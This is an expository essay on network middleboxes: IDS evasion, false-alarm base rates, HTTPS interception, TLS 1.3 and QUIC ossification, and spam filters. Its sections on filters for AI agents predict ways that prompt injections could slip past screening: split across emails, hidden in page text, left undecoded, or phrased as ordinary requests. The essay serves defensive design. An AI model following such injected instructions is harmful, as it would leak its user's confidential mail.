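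Some ambiguities remain after normalization. TCP lets a sender mark a point in the data as urgent. If the sender marks the b in "robot", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Both readings are legitimate, so the normalizer has no basis for choosing one. Handley and colleagues doubted that this case mattered much in practice, because the programs they knew of used one setting throughout a connection and a monitor could follow both readings. But they confined their work to the lower layers of the network because no normalizer could track the state of every application.

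### The same gap in current products

Snort and Suricata, two widely used monitors, let an administrator list which overlap rule each computer follows. *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017) calls such a list unmanageable on a large network, where computers often change addresses and many share one. The study treated every machine as a Windows computer.

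The rules also go out of date. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rules in Snort and Suricata were based on research from 2005 and 2007, and that Windows and Linux have since changed how they reassemble fragments. Snort, Suricata and a third monitor, Zeek, still handled some overlaps differently from current operating systems. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) adds that a rule that works in simple cases can fail in complicated ones. In one TCP scenario, Snort and Suricata matched the latest Windows, Debian and OpenBSD whenever two segments overlapped. With three overlapping segments, only Snort's rule for Windows still matched in every case.

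Web application firewalls, which inspect requests to websites, have the same weakness at a level closer to the content an agent reads. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) altered only the structure around the text of each attack. A web form, for example, can separate its fields with a marker called a boundary. One of their requests declared a decoy boundary and supplied the real one in two pieces. The firewall used the decoy and missed the attack, but the website's software joined the pieces and read the attack.

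Akhavani and colleagues confirmed 1,207 such bypasses, including some that worked against products from Cloudflare, Microsoft and Google. They also built a normalizer that checks requests against the published standards, and it corrected or blocked every bypass they reported. This is good evidence that normalization works where a standard defines the right reading.

### Why most alarms can be false

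Ptacek and Newsham recommended that a monitor report any ambiguity it cannot resolve. They considered this better than nothing, since connections made up entirely of overlapping segments are almost certainly attacks. Handley and colleagues were less hopeful, because faulty but benign software also produces strange traffic, including overlapping segments with inconsistent data.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), used Bayes' rule to explain why most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of 10,000 emails. The rule follows from counting the documents that are both malicious and flagged in two ways. Their share of all documents equals P(malicious) × P(alarm | malicious), where the vertical bar means "given". It also equals P(alarm) × P(malicious | alarm). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(alarm) gives:

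P(malicious | alarm) = P(malicious) × P(alarm | malicious) ÷ P(alarm)

Alarms come from malicious and harmless documents, so:

P(alarm) = P(malicious) × P(alarm | malicious) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter detects 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million documents, 1,000 are malicious, and the filter catches 990 of them. It also flags 99,990 harmless ones, so about 1% of its roughly 101,000 alarms are real. At a minute per alarm, reviewing them would take one person about a year of working days.

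| Change to the example | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Perfect detection | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% instead of 1% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Attacks 100 times more common (1 in 100) | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |

Better detection hardly helps, because harmless documents far outnumber malicious ones. If attacks became a hundred times more common, half of the same filter's alarms would be real. The web archive search described earlier confirmed injections on only about one page in 124,000, though it would have missed any that lacked the phrases it searched for. At that frequency, the filter would raise about 80 real alarms and 100,000 false ones per 10 million pages.

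An operator can raise the share of flagged documents that are malicious by running a second filter on the documents the first one flags. About 1 in 100 of those documents is malicious. A second filter with the same accuracy would leave about 980 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. This assumes the filters make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if their developers trained them on similar examples.

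Axelsson's scenario was a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusive record, its false positive rate would have to be as low as about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson thought that an administrator would ignore a system whose alarms were false half the time. Axelsson based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

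Published tests suggested that detectors looking for unusual behavior produced far too many false alarms. The best signature-based detectors came close to Axelsson's requirement, but in the largest test, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems.

### Where inspection works well

Signatures are good at catching known attacks. A narrow signature rarely matches harmless traffic, so it can avoid most of the base-rate problem. A broader one can catch more variations of an attack, but Axelsson notes that it also causes more false alarms.

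A monitor on a shared link can record attacks on many machines. Ptacek and Newsham warn that these records may contain forged addresses, and that the monitor's replay of a session may differ from what the target received.

Inspection is particularly useful in front of machines that nobody can patch. If the maker of a hospital scanner has stopped issuing updates, the hospital can still block a known attack by putting an inspection device in front of the scanner. An operator who rents a language model and can't retrain it is in a similar position. The device has to be able to read the contents, so if they are encrypted, it needs the keys.

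### Two predictions for filters on agents

The history of network monitoring suggests that attackers will evade filters wherever the filter and the model read content differently. A filter might read only the start of a long document, ignore hidden parts of a web page that the agent's browser tool passes on, or fail to decode text that the model can decode. An attacker could also split an instruction between two emails. If the filter checks each email separately but the model receives both in one context, the split instruction works like the packet fragments that got past all four products in 1998.

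Like the normalizer, operators can convert each document to plain text once, remove invisible characters, and give the same result to the filter and the model. This should prevent many differences in how the two read a document, although some tasks need the layout and formatting that it removes. It can't prevent all of them, because no published standard defines how a language model will respond to an English sentence. Two models can respond differently to the same characters, much as one program can read "robot" and another "root" from the same packets.

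The second prediction is that false alarms will limit how strictly operators can set their filters. Blocking flagged documents automatically saves the year of reviewing, but in the example above it withholds about 101 harmless documents for every malicious one. If the model would have followed only one in five of the injections, the filter withholds about 500 harmless documents for every attack it prevents. That may be worthwhile for an assistant that can send money or confidential mail, but not for one that only summarizes newsletters. A manager who receives 100 harmless emails a day would lose about one of them, perhaps an invoice or a customer's complaint. If she objects, the operator can loosen the filter, but more injections will reach the model.

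## HTTPS interception: what it cost to inspect encrypted traffic

Most web traffic now uses HTTPS, which relies on a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security) to encrypt what the browser and the website send each other. A network monitor between them can still read addresses and measure the size and timing of packets, but it can't read the contents. Companies and antivirus makers that wanted to keep scanning the contents had to intercept the connection and decrypt the traffic.

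### How a proxy gets inside

When the finance manager opens her bank's website, the site sends her browser a certificate, a file that ties the bank's name to an encryption key. An organization called a certificate authority has signed the certificate. Her computer stores the root certificates of trusted authorities, and her browser accepts a site's certificate if its signatures lead back to any of them. Any trusted authority can vouch for any website, so adding an authority to the computer's list gives it a lot of power.

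Her employer can use this to inspect her traffic:

1. An administrator installs the root certificate of the company's proxy on her laptop. (An antivirus program adds its own during installation.)
2. Her browser tries to connect to the bank. The proxy intercepts the attempt and replies with a certificate in the bank's name, which it has just generated and signed.
3. The browser finds the proxy's root certificate on its list and completes the connection without a warning.
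4. The proxy decrypts her request and scans the plain text.
5. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to the real bank, and relays data in both directions.

Bursztein's *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* describes the result as mostly invisible. To notice it, the manager would have to open the certificate and check who signed it.

Her connection now has the same weakness as a file transfer through MIT's faulty gateway. Encryption protects the data on each hop, as the checksums did, but not inside the machine between the hops. Her browser can check only the proxy's certificate and has to rely on the proxy to check the bank's. *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)* (Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, 2015) points out that her browser can't even confirm that the proxy's connection to the bank is encrypted.

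The proxy's signing key also needs protection. In 2015, Lenovo was selling laptops with an advertising program called Superfish, which intercepted connections in the same way. According to Team Poppyseed's *TLS Interception and SSL Inspection*, every copy contained the same signing key, and a researcher soon cracked its password, the name of the company that made the interception software. Anyone with that key could impersonate any website to those laptops.

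### Nearly eight billion handshakes

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found at least ten times as much interception as two earlier studies, which had found it on 0.2% and 0.4% of connections. They identified it by looking for a mismatch that websites can detect.

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, whose first message lists the encryption methods and optional features that the sender supports, in an order that differs between browsers. Once the connection is open, the browser also sends its name in the User-Agent header. An intercepting proxy usually passes the header along but makes its own handshake with the website. If the header names Chrome but Chrome cannot produce that handshake, something has intercepted the connection. For example, none of the four major browsers had ever supported a feature called Heartbeat, but 82% of the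 intercepted connections offered it. This test misses proxies that copy the browser's handshake.

Durumeric and colleagues applied the test to 7.75 billion handshakes at three places: Mozilla's update servers, a set of popular shopping sites, and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of many sites. Mozilla's servers gave the cleanest data, because hardly anything except Firefox connects to them. But Firefox keeps its own list of root certificates, and some antivirus products don't intercept it. At Cloudflare, the first count put interception at 31%, probably because many automated programs falsely claim to be browsers. Keeping only large American networks that mainly serve ordinary users brought the figure down to 10.9%.

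They then graded the security of each connection. An A meant it was as secure as a modern browser's. A B meant its settings were less than ideal but not vulnerable to any known attack. A C meant it was vulnerable to a known attack. An F meant an attacker on the network path could intercept and decrypt it, for instance because the product accepted forged certificates. They compared the grade of the browser named in the header with the grade of the handshake that reached the website.

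| Where and when | Connections intercepted | Of these, weaker than the browser's own | Of these, severely broken (F) | Of these, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers, February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites, August and September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares of weakened connections (97%, 32% and 54%), but its results table and the slides from the authors' talk both give the lower figures.

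Multiplying the interception rate by the share graded F shows that between 1.1% and 1.7% of all connections were both intercepted and severely broken. A few of those came from browsers so old that they would have earned an F anyway. Interception could not improve Firefox's grade, since every version in the sample started with an A. One handshake, produced by unidentified Android software using an Android 4 encryption library, made up 21.6% of the intercepted Firefox connections. It offered ciphers weak enough for an F, so it accounts for more than half of the severely broken Firefox connections.

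Corporate proxies did worse than average. Durumeric and colleagues could identify some of them in the shopping data by the headers they add to traffic. These proxies weakened 62.3% of the connections they handled and left 58.1% severely broken.

Laboratory tests helped explain why. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate devices weakened connections, and 5 earned an F. Of 20 antivirus, parental-control and similar products, 18 weakened connections and 10 earned an F. Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway didn't check websites' certificates at all, so it would have relayed the manager's password to anyone who impersonated her bank. Blue Coat's device, the only corporate one to earn an A, copied the browser's list of ciphers. No product performed the extra checks that browser makers had built outside TLS, such as checking certificates against their own lists of revoked ones.

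Durumeric and colleagues reported the flaws to the manufacturers. Some fixed them, but many didn't reply, and several said that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility.

Much of this was carelessness that a competent vendor could avoid. A more lasting difficulty is that an intercepting product has to repeat security work the browser already does and keep up as browsers improve. Bursztein, who co-wrote the paper, notes that these products lacked the automatic updates browsers had. The measurements are a decade old, so the rates describe the products of 2015 and 2016 rather than today's.

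### The operators' case

Durumeric and colleagues measured the damage to encryption but not the attacks that inspection stopped. Grooten (2017), in *Security products and HTTPS*, argues that inspection can still be worthwhile despite that damage, because malicious websites increasingly use HTTPS and many people browse with outdated software. To exploit a proxy's weak ciphers, an attacker first has to get onto the network path, which is hard, and there are easier ways to steal the same information. Grooten thinks this is why vendors put more effort into tracking phishing sites than into implementing TLS correctly, though he sees no excuse for their mistakes. He accepts interception by an employer whose staff can use their phones instead, but not by a government.

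This is a reasonable argument for an office of ordinary users, but Grooten gives no figure for the infections that HTTPS inspection prevents, so the net benefit is unknown. US-CERT (2017), the American government's computer emergency team, advised organizations to weigh the pros and cons before installing such products.

*Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) gives the fullest account of what operators stood to lose. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, published it as RFC 8404, which describes operators' practices without endorsing them. Companies inspect outgoing traffic for trade secrets, customer records and other data that should stay inside, a practice called data-loss prevention. They also look for incoming malware and for infected machines that contact their controllers. Much malware hides its communications inside TLS, so a company that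 stops decrypting traffic can no longer inspect them.

Encryption also makes faults harder to trace. A single purchase may pass through several servers, and Moriarty and Morton report that engineers often decrypt packets to follow it because the servers' logs are inadequate. Spam filters that depend on content stop working if the sender encrypts the message itself. Monitoring software that can read less of each packet has to rely more on traffic patterns, which makes it less accurate. Some controls still work, such as blocking websites by name.

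Operators have also cited legal duties, with less support. In *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*, de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot (2020) checked a claim by Cisco engineers that the latest version of TLS conflicted with security rules for payment cards and electricity grids. They found no conflicting requirement in either set of rules. Encryption does hide the contents of traffic from court-ordered wiretaps, but the European and Australian data-retention laws the survey covered seemed to require only records of connections or sites visited.

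They also compared what each party would gain from 19 uses of decrypted traffic, and found none in which the user's side and the website's side both had a strong interest. For instance, a company that wants to stop leaks gets little help from the websites its employees visit. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot concluded that a scheme requiring cooperation from both ends was unlikely to win support.

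### Searching text without decrypting it

Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015) tried to keep both inspection and privacy with *BlindBox*. The sender encrypts a web page as usual, but also cuts the text into short pieces and encrypts each piece separately under a second key. The middlebox holds a list of attack keywords encrypted under the same key, so it can find matches without reading the text. A cryptographic exchange at the start of the connection gives the middlebox the encrypted keywords without revealing the key to it or the keywords to the endpoints.

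Such a middlebox can detect more if it is allowed to learn more about the traffic. Matching a single keyword is enough for a parental filter, but it covers at most 5% of the rules in the four intrusion-detection collections that Sherry and colleagues examined. Combining several keywords covers 29% to 67% of the rules, and the rest can only be checked against the plain text.

For those, Sherry and colleagues proposed "probable cause" decryption, in which a suspicious keyword unlocks the connection. With each encrypted piece of text, the sender includes a masked copy of the connection's main key:

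masked key = main key ⊕ f(piece)

The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits so that applying the same value twice cancels it out. The middlebox can compute f only for keywords on its list. If a keyword matches the piece, masked key ⊕ f(keyword) = main key, and the middlebox can decrypt the whole connection. Otherwise, the key stays hidden.

BlindBox scanned traffic quickly enough, at 166 megabits a second, but setting up a connection with 3,000 rules took 97 seconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for ordinary HTTPS. The extra encrypted pieces also made the data for a typical popular page 2.5 times as large. Sherry and colleagues judged the system practical for long-lived connections but not for short ones with thousands of rules. BlindBox also needs at least one honest endpoint, because two dishonest ones can encrypt their messages with their own key before BlindBox processes them. In *PrivBox*,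 Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) proposed a new way to prepare the encrypted rules.

### Admitting the middlebox openly

Multi-Context TLS, or mcTLS, lets a middlebox read traffic only if both ends agree. The browser and the website divide their communication into parts, such as the headers and body of each request and response. Each part has separate keys for reading it and for changing it. The browser and the website each generate half of every key, and a middlebox needs both halves. A company's virus scanner could therefore get permission to read pages but not change them, and a bank could refuse access by withholding its halves.

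Naylor and colleagues found little effect on page load times. Their test server could accept 23% to 35% fewer new connections than with ordinary interception, because it had to encrypt and distribute its half-keys. The browser could do this work instead, but then the website would lose its veto. Naylor and colleagues left open how to explain to users which parties can read or change which data, and acknowledged that under any protocol, each additional party gives attackers another place to find a bug.

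A harder problem was getting websites and browser makers to adopt it. Durumeric and colleagues describe "great hostility" in standards groups toward features that would make interception safer. Meanwhile, Chrome and Firefox skipped one of their certificate checks whenever an administrator had installed the root certificate, so ordinary interception, though less secure, needed agreement only from whoever controlled the computer.

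### A variant of TLS for data centers

Some companies only wanted to read traffic on their own networks. With older versions of TLS, they could often do this by giving a monitor a copy of the server's private key, which let it decrypt recorded traffic. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, ended this by requiring fresh keys for each connection.

In the simplest form of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, while the server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ, from which they derive the encryption keys. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out a from gᵃ or b from gᵇ. The server normally discards b afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later can't decrypt recordings of earlier traffic. This property is called forward secrecy.

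The European standards organization ETSI published a variant, now called Enterprise Transport Security, in which the server keeps the same b for many connections and gives the monitor a copy. The monitor can then take gᵃ from the recorded traffic and compute gᵃᵇ, but so can anyone who steals b.

An American banking association promoted the variant, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation called on people not to use it, and a draft from the American Civil Liberties Union proposed that browsers refuse to connect to servers that used it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the variant for its lack of forward secrecy. ETSI asked NIST, the American standards agency, to delay its TLS guidelines until they could include the variant, but NIST refused.

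De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot think some of this criticism is misdirected. In the uses ETSI describes, a visitor's connection uses ordinary TLS across the public internet and ends at the edge of the company's network. The variant covers only traffic inside the network, which the company might otherwise send unencrypted. They do object to the server that distributes the keys, because it is complicated to run and gives attackers another target.

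### Inspection at the endpoints

Software on the user's own device can read a message before encryption or after decryption, without a second connection. Moriarty and Morton report that some large companies effectively monitor their computers this way, although employees' personal devices are harder to cover. Durumeric and colleagues urged antivirus makers to reconsider interception because their programs already had access to the computer's files and the browser's memory.

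Some antivirus programs now take the keys from the browser instead. Chrome and Firefox can write the secrets for each connection to a file, and the antivirus program uses them to decrypt a copy of the traffic. The browser still connects to the website and checks the certificate itself, which avoids the weak second handshake. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot warn that malware can exploit the same feature.

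Websites have moved some inspection to content delivery companies such as Cloudflare. A site can share its private key with the company or let the company obtain certificates in the site's name. The company then decrypts visitors' requests and can block attacks before they reach the site. Visitors whose browsers show a secure connection usually don't know that the connection ends at the delivery company.

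### Predictions for filters on agents

An email assistant's operator already has the manager's mail in plain text, so its filter needs no substitute certificates, and the cryptographic mistakes of 2016 have no direct equivalent. The operator also controls the filter and the agent, so it doesn't need the kind of agreement that mcTLS required. But two other drawbacks of interception probably still apply.

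A filter that reads everything becomes a component that the manager has to trust and an attacker can target. *A Formal Treatment of Accountable Proxying over TLS* makes this point about middleboxes in encrypted connections. If her company sends all its mail to an outside vendor for screening, a break-in at the vendor could expose the same confidential messages that the injection was meant to steal. The filter also has to process hostile material, which is dangerous even for software that doesn't use a language model. Durumeric and colleagues counted ten vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in Avast's antivirus software within eight months, including one that let an attacker use a specially made certificate to run code.

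The damage an attacker can do through a filter depends on what the filter is able to do. Naylor and colleagues listed eight common kinds of middlebox and found that none needed to both read and change all the data. A filter that can only label emails can't forward any, even if an attacker fools it. A filter that can rewrite emails is riskier, because an attacker who controls it could add instructions to a message from somebody the manager trusts.

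A filter is also less accurate when it lacks context. BlindBox's coverage of intrusion rules rose from at most 5% to 100% as the middlebox gained access to more of the traffic. A vendor that receives each email without the manager's request or the agent's earlier steps is similarly limited. The operator can supply the whole conversation, but then a breach of the filter would expose more.

An operator could adopt BlindBox's compromise by screening each email on its own and passing the full conversation to a second, more trusted checker only when the first filter flags one. Most conversations would then stay private. But an injection worded as an ordinary request, such as one to send a signed contract to a supplier's lawyers, might never trigger the second check.

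## TLS 1.3, QUIC and spam filters: what middleboxes broke and why many stayed

HTTPS interception mostly harmed the people behind the proxy. Middleboxes also affect people who never bought or used one, by making the internet's protocols harder to change, a problem network engineers call ossification.

Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* how firewalls come to fail on new protocol versions. Protocol designers leave room for later changes, for instance by including a version number, but for years every sender uses the same number. Firewall developers test against the traffic they can observe, so they don't notice if their product fails on any other number. They find out when a new version appears, but by then thousands of offices may be using the firewall. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this to a door hinge that rusts shut because people rarely open the door.

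Some middleboxes also block unfamiliar traffic by design. *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?* (Böck, 2017) quotes the engineer Rich Salz, who calls this "fail closed". It is a reasonable default for a security product because unfamiliar traffic may be an attack, but it also blocks new protocols.

### Which changes to TCP still worked

*Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (Honda, Nishida and colleagues, 2011) measured how much TCP could still be changed. Volunteers ran a test program on 142 networks in 24 countries. The program sent specially built packets to a server on a network without middleboxes, and the server returned a copy of the headers it had received. Any difference between the headers sent and the headers received showed that a device on the path had changed them.

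Designers add features to TCP through options, extra fields that a computer ignores if it doesn't recognize them. Honda and colleagues put an unregistered option in the packet that opens a connection. It arrived intact on 96% of paths when they used a port with no assigned purpose, but on only 86% with the port for unencrypted web pages, where proxies are common. On the other paths, a middlebox removed the option but the connection still opened, so the computers could have continued with ordinary TCP.

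Subtler changes did worse. In one test, the volunteer's computer acknowledged data that had never passed through the middlebox, as might happen if a new feature split a connection across two routes, and about a quarter of paths interfered.

Some firewalls also replaced TCP's sequence numbers, because many computers used predictable starting numbers that helped attackers forge packets. But if a new feature repeats a sequence number inside an option, such a firewall may change the original and not the copy. On the unassigned port, five of the nine paths that changed sequence numbers let unknown options through, so this mismatch could occur in practice.

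Honda and colleagues concluded that designers could still extend TCP if they planned around the middleboxes. That may be optimistic for enterprise networks, because the study covered only 17 of them and many of its volunteers were internet engineers. Tests of the opening exchange can also miss later problems. Paasch reports in *Lessons learned* that some middleboxes let through the first packets that use a new feature, then disrupt the rest of the connection.

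### How TLS 1.3 came to look like TLS 1.2

When a browser opens a TLS connection, it names the newest version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version both support. Sullivan recounts that when browsers first offered TLS 1.2, some servers closed the connection. Browsers then retried with older versions, so an attacker on the network could fake a few failures and force both sides back to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS. In October 2014, Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals data encrypted with SSL 3.0.

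More than 3% of servers rejected TLS 1.3's version number, and browser makers didn't want to go back to retrying failed connections with an older version. The protocol's designers left the old field set to TLS 1.2 and put the true version in an extension that older servers ignore. Most servers accepted this, but Chrome and Firefox developers then found that middleboxes were breaking connections. TLS 1.3 had dropped several fields that no longer served a purpose, and some inspection devices required them.

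Engineers put the useless fields back. According to Cloudflare, the new handshake imitated an older version of TLS resuming an earlier connection, in which the website doesn't send its certificate. In the clearest test, described in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017), about 160,000 copies of Firefox tried each of TLS 1.2, plain TLS 1.3 and disguised TLS 1.3 five times, in shuffled order. A version counted as failing on a computer only if all five attempts failed.

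| Trial in 2017 | TLS 1.2 failures | Plain TLS 1.3 failures | Disguised TLS 1.3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare (Sullivan) | 2.2% | 3.9% | |
| Chrome to Gmail (Sullivan) | 1.7% | 7.7% | |
| Chrome, later trial (Sullivan) | 1.4% | | 1.2% |
| Firefox to Gmail (Rescorla) | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Because Rescorla compared the versions on the same computers, differences between users can't explain the gap. A failure rate one or two percentage points higher is too high for a browser maker, which can't release an update that cuts off one user in a hundred. In December 2017, only 0.06% of connections to Cloudflare's websites used TLS 1.3. The share rose to 5–6% after Chrome and Firefox turned on the disguised version by default. The IETF's 2026 revision of the TLS 1.3 standard still describes the disguise.

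Faulty proxies also delayed a security feature. A TLS 1.3 server that has to use an older version puts a signal in the random number it sends, so the browser can tell whether an attacker forced the change. According to *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome*, some proxies appeared to copy the website's number instead of generating their own, which caused false alarms. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, planned to limit the check at first to certificates from public authorities, which intercepting proxies can't use.

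### A school district goes offline

In February 2017, an automatic update to Chrome 56 turned on TLS 1.3 for many users. The public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, filtered web traffic through a Blue Coat proxy, which should have negotiated TLS 1.2 but ended the connections instead. Team Poppyseed reports that almost a third of the district's 50,000 Chromebooks went offline, while a tweet quoted in TechTarget's *Chrome backs out of TLS 1.3 support after proxy issues* puts the figure at half of 120,000. The laptops flickered between the login screen and a message that the network was unavailable, according to SecurityWeek's *TLS Bug in Blue Coat Proxy Breaks Chromebooks, PCs*.

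Google said it had told Blue Coat about the change to TLS 1.3 months earlier. Blue Coat had earned its A grade on existing encryption, but its proxy failed on the new version. Google responded by turning off TLS 1.3 in Chrome 56, including for people whose networks had no proxy.

Chrome 124 introduced a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, which made the browser's first message too large for one packet. Versa Networks, a firewall maker, reports that connections failed in a similar way when the pieces reached its inspecting firewall out of order. The company released a fix in March 2025.

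One way to prevent such failures is to keep using the flexible parts of a protocol. Under a proposal called GREASE, browsers add random, meaningless values wherever a protocol allows new ones. A server that rejects unknown values then fails while its developers are still working on it. Sullivan notes that GREASE is aimed at servers, so it may not help with middleboxes.

### QUIC hides what middleboxes might depend on

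Google's engineers went further with QUIC, a protocol that replaces TCP for much web traffic. It runs on UDP, an older, simpler protocol that most middleboxes let through, and it encrypts most of what TCP leaves readable. *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017) says the encryption was partly meant to prevent ossification.

In October 2016, Google changed a single bit in QUIC's unencrypted header. One brand of firewall had been blocking QUIC completely, so browsers fell back to TCP. After the change, the firewall let the first packets through and blocked the later ones. Browsers therefore treated QUIC as working, didn't fall back, and lost their connections. Google reversed the change, and the manufacturer updated the firewall over the following month.

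Langley and colleagues describe a "deployment impossibility cycle". A new protocol must work with a huge range of middleboxes before it can be widely used, but manufacturers adapt their products only after it is widely used. They conclude that only encryption could ensure that a middlebox wouldn't depend on a field.

Operators lose some access to traffic in return. Kühlewind and Trammell explain in *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* that devices on the path can't read packet numbers, and that the receiver discards any packet they change. These devices can still read the version and connection identifiers, and QUIC offers one bit that the endpoints can choose to flip so that operators can measure delays.

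Readers of *QUIC as a solution to protocol ossification* (Corbet, 2018) argued over whether this was fair. One wrote that what Google calls ossification is often a network's owner exercising control over it, and that encryption moves this control to companies such as Google. Another described a web firewall that began blocking pages embedded in other sites, a common trick in fraud. This broke the reader's own product, which used the same technique for a legitimate partner. The firewall's team added an exception, but a colleague later mistook it for an error and removed it, breaking the product again.

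The first reader has a point about Google's power, since the company controls a major browser and many of the websites that browser connects to. But a school can still block QUIC or install software on its own laptops. In 2016, Langley and colleagues found that 4.4% of video clients couldn't use QUIC, mostly in corporate networks.

### Organizations kept buying middleboxes

Despite all this, companies bought middleboxes in large numbers. *Making Middleboxes Someone Else's Problem* (Sherry, Hasan and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 57 enterprise networks. Those with more than 100,000 computers averaged 1,946 middleboxes and 2,850 routers, while small networks averaged about ten middleboxes and seven routers. The operators of the largest networks had each spent more than $1 million on middlebox hardware in five years.

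Middleboxes also took a lot of work to run. Even small networks typically employed 6 to 25 people to manage their equipment, and two-thirds of administrators named misconfiguration as the most common cause of firewall failures. Administrators replaced the devices about every four years, so many kept buying them when they could have stopped, although the survey doesn't show that the devices were worth the money.

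Three kinds of middlebox have easily understood uses. An address translator needs only the addresses and port numbers on each packet to let a household or office share one public internet address. A basic firewall needs only a short list of rules from a printer's owner to stop strangers from connecting to the printer. A denial-of-service scrubber filters out floods of junk traffic aimed at a website. The website can't do this itself if the flood fills its connection, because real visitors' packets get lost before they arrive.

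Address translators cause ossification too. Many can't handle a completely new protocol, which is one reason QUIC runs on UDP. Even with UDP, they can't detect when a QUIC connection has ended, so they use timers and sometimes change the port of a connection that is still active. QUIC's designers added the connection identifier partly to handle these port changes.

### How a spam filter reaches a verdict

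Spam filtering is the best counterexample to the idea that inspection belongs only at the endpoints. The filter runs on a mail server and classifies users' messages by their meaning, and most people would be unhappy without it.

The IETF's mail server added a spam score to Rescorla's emailed report on Firefox. The server adds up points from separate tests and marks a message as spam if the total reaches 5.

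| Test result | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording closely resembles legitimate mail | −1.9 |
| Message carries a digital signature | +0.1 |
| Signature is valid | −0.1 |
| Message contains web formatting | +0.001 |
| Sending server is on a list of known senders, with no special trust | −0.0001 |
| A service that lists suspicious links refused the lookup | +0.001 |
| Total | −1.898 |

The wording test uses Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, it starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

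odds after reading = starting odds × [P(word 1 | spam) ÷ P(word 1 | legitimate)] × [P(word 2 | spam) ÷ P(word 2 | legitimate)] × …

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1. If "lottery" appears in 1 in 50 spam messages and 1 in 5,000 legitimate ones, its presence multiplies the odds by 100. If "agenda" is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, its presence divides the odds by 10. Two words like "agenda" cancel out "lottery", so padding spam with newsletter text can get it past the filter.

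The filter needs examples of both kinds of mail to estimate these ratios, and a large provider gets them from its users. If a spammer sends the same message to 200,000 mailboxes and the first few hundred recipients report it, the provider can move the remaining copies to spam folders before most people open them. A single recipient can't do this because they have only one copy and no others to compare it with.

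Spam filters also avoid most of the base-rate problem. If half of 10,000 emails are spam, a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail will flag 4,950 spam emails and 50 legitimate ones. When only one document in 10,000 was malicious, the same accuracy produced about a hundred false alarms for every malicious document caught.

### What sender authentication added

Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line, so a provider couldn't reliably connect a message to its sender's past behavior. Three standards now help. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the signing domain publishes. DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets its owner tell receivers what to do with mail that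 fails.

Rescorla's message came from an rtfm.com address, but its valid DKIM signature belonged to a domain Google used for its business customers. Without a check that the two domains matched, the signature showed that Google's mail service had handled the message, but not that rtfm.com had approved it.

Authentication lets an endpoint give the middle information that the middle couldn't otherwise get. It doesn't show whether a message is honest, because a fraudster can register a domain and sign every email correctly. That is why a valid signature earned Rescorla's message no net points. But once a provider knows which domain sent a message, it can judge that domain by its record. In February 2024, Gmail began requiring anyone who sends its users at least 5,000 messages a day to use all three standards and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

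Authentication can fail when a server between sender and recipient changes a message. A mailing list that adds a footer, for example, usually invalidates the original signature.

### Criteria for a filter on agents

Four differences help explain why people kept some middleboxes and regretted others.

| Middlebox | Does the task need the endpoint's knowledge? | What happens after a mistake? | Who chose it? | Does it use patterns across many users? |
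|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address translator | No | A connection drops and the program reconnects | The network's owner | No |
| Denial-of-service scrubber | Very little | Some visitors can't connect for a while | The website's owner | Yes |
| Spam filter | Sometimes | The recipient looks in the spam folder or deletes the spam | The recipient's provider or employer | Yes |
| HTTPS proxy | Yes, it has to repeat the browser's security checks | An attacker may read private data unnoticed | An employer, a school or an antivirus user | Only for recognizing threats |

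The first criterion favors a filter that looks for hidden text, invisible characters or wording from a known attack, because it can do this without knowing what the finance manager asked her assistant to do. A filter that has to decide whether the assistant should send a contract to a supplier's lawyers is more like the web firewall that kept breaking a legitimate product.

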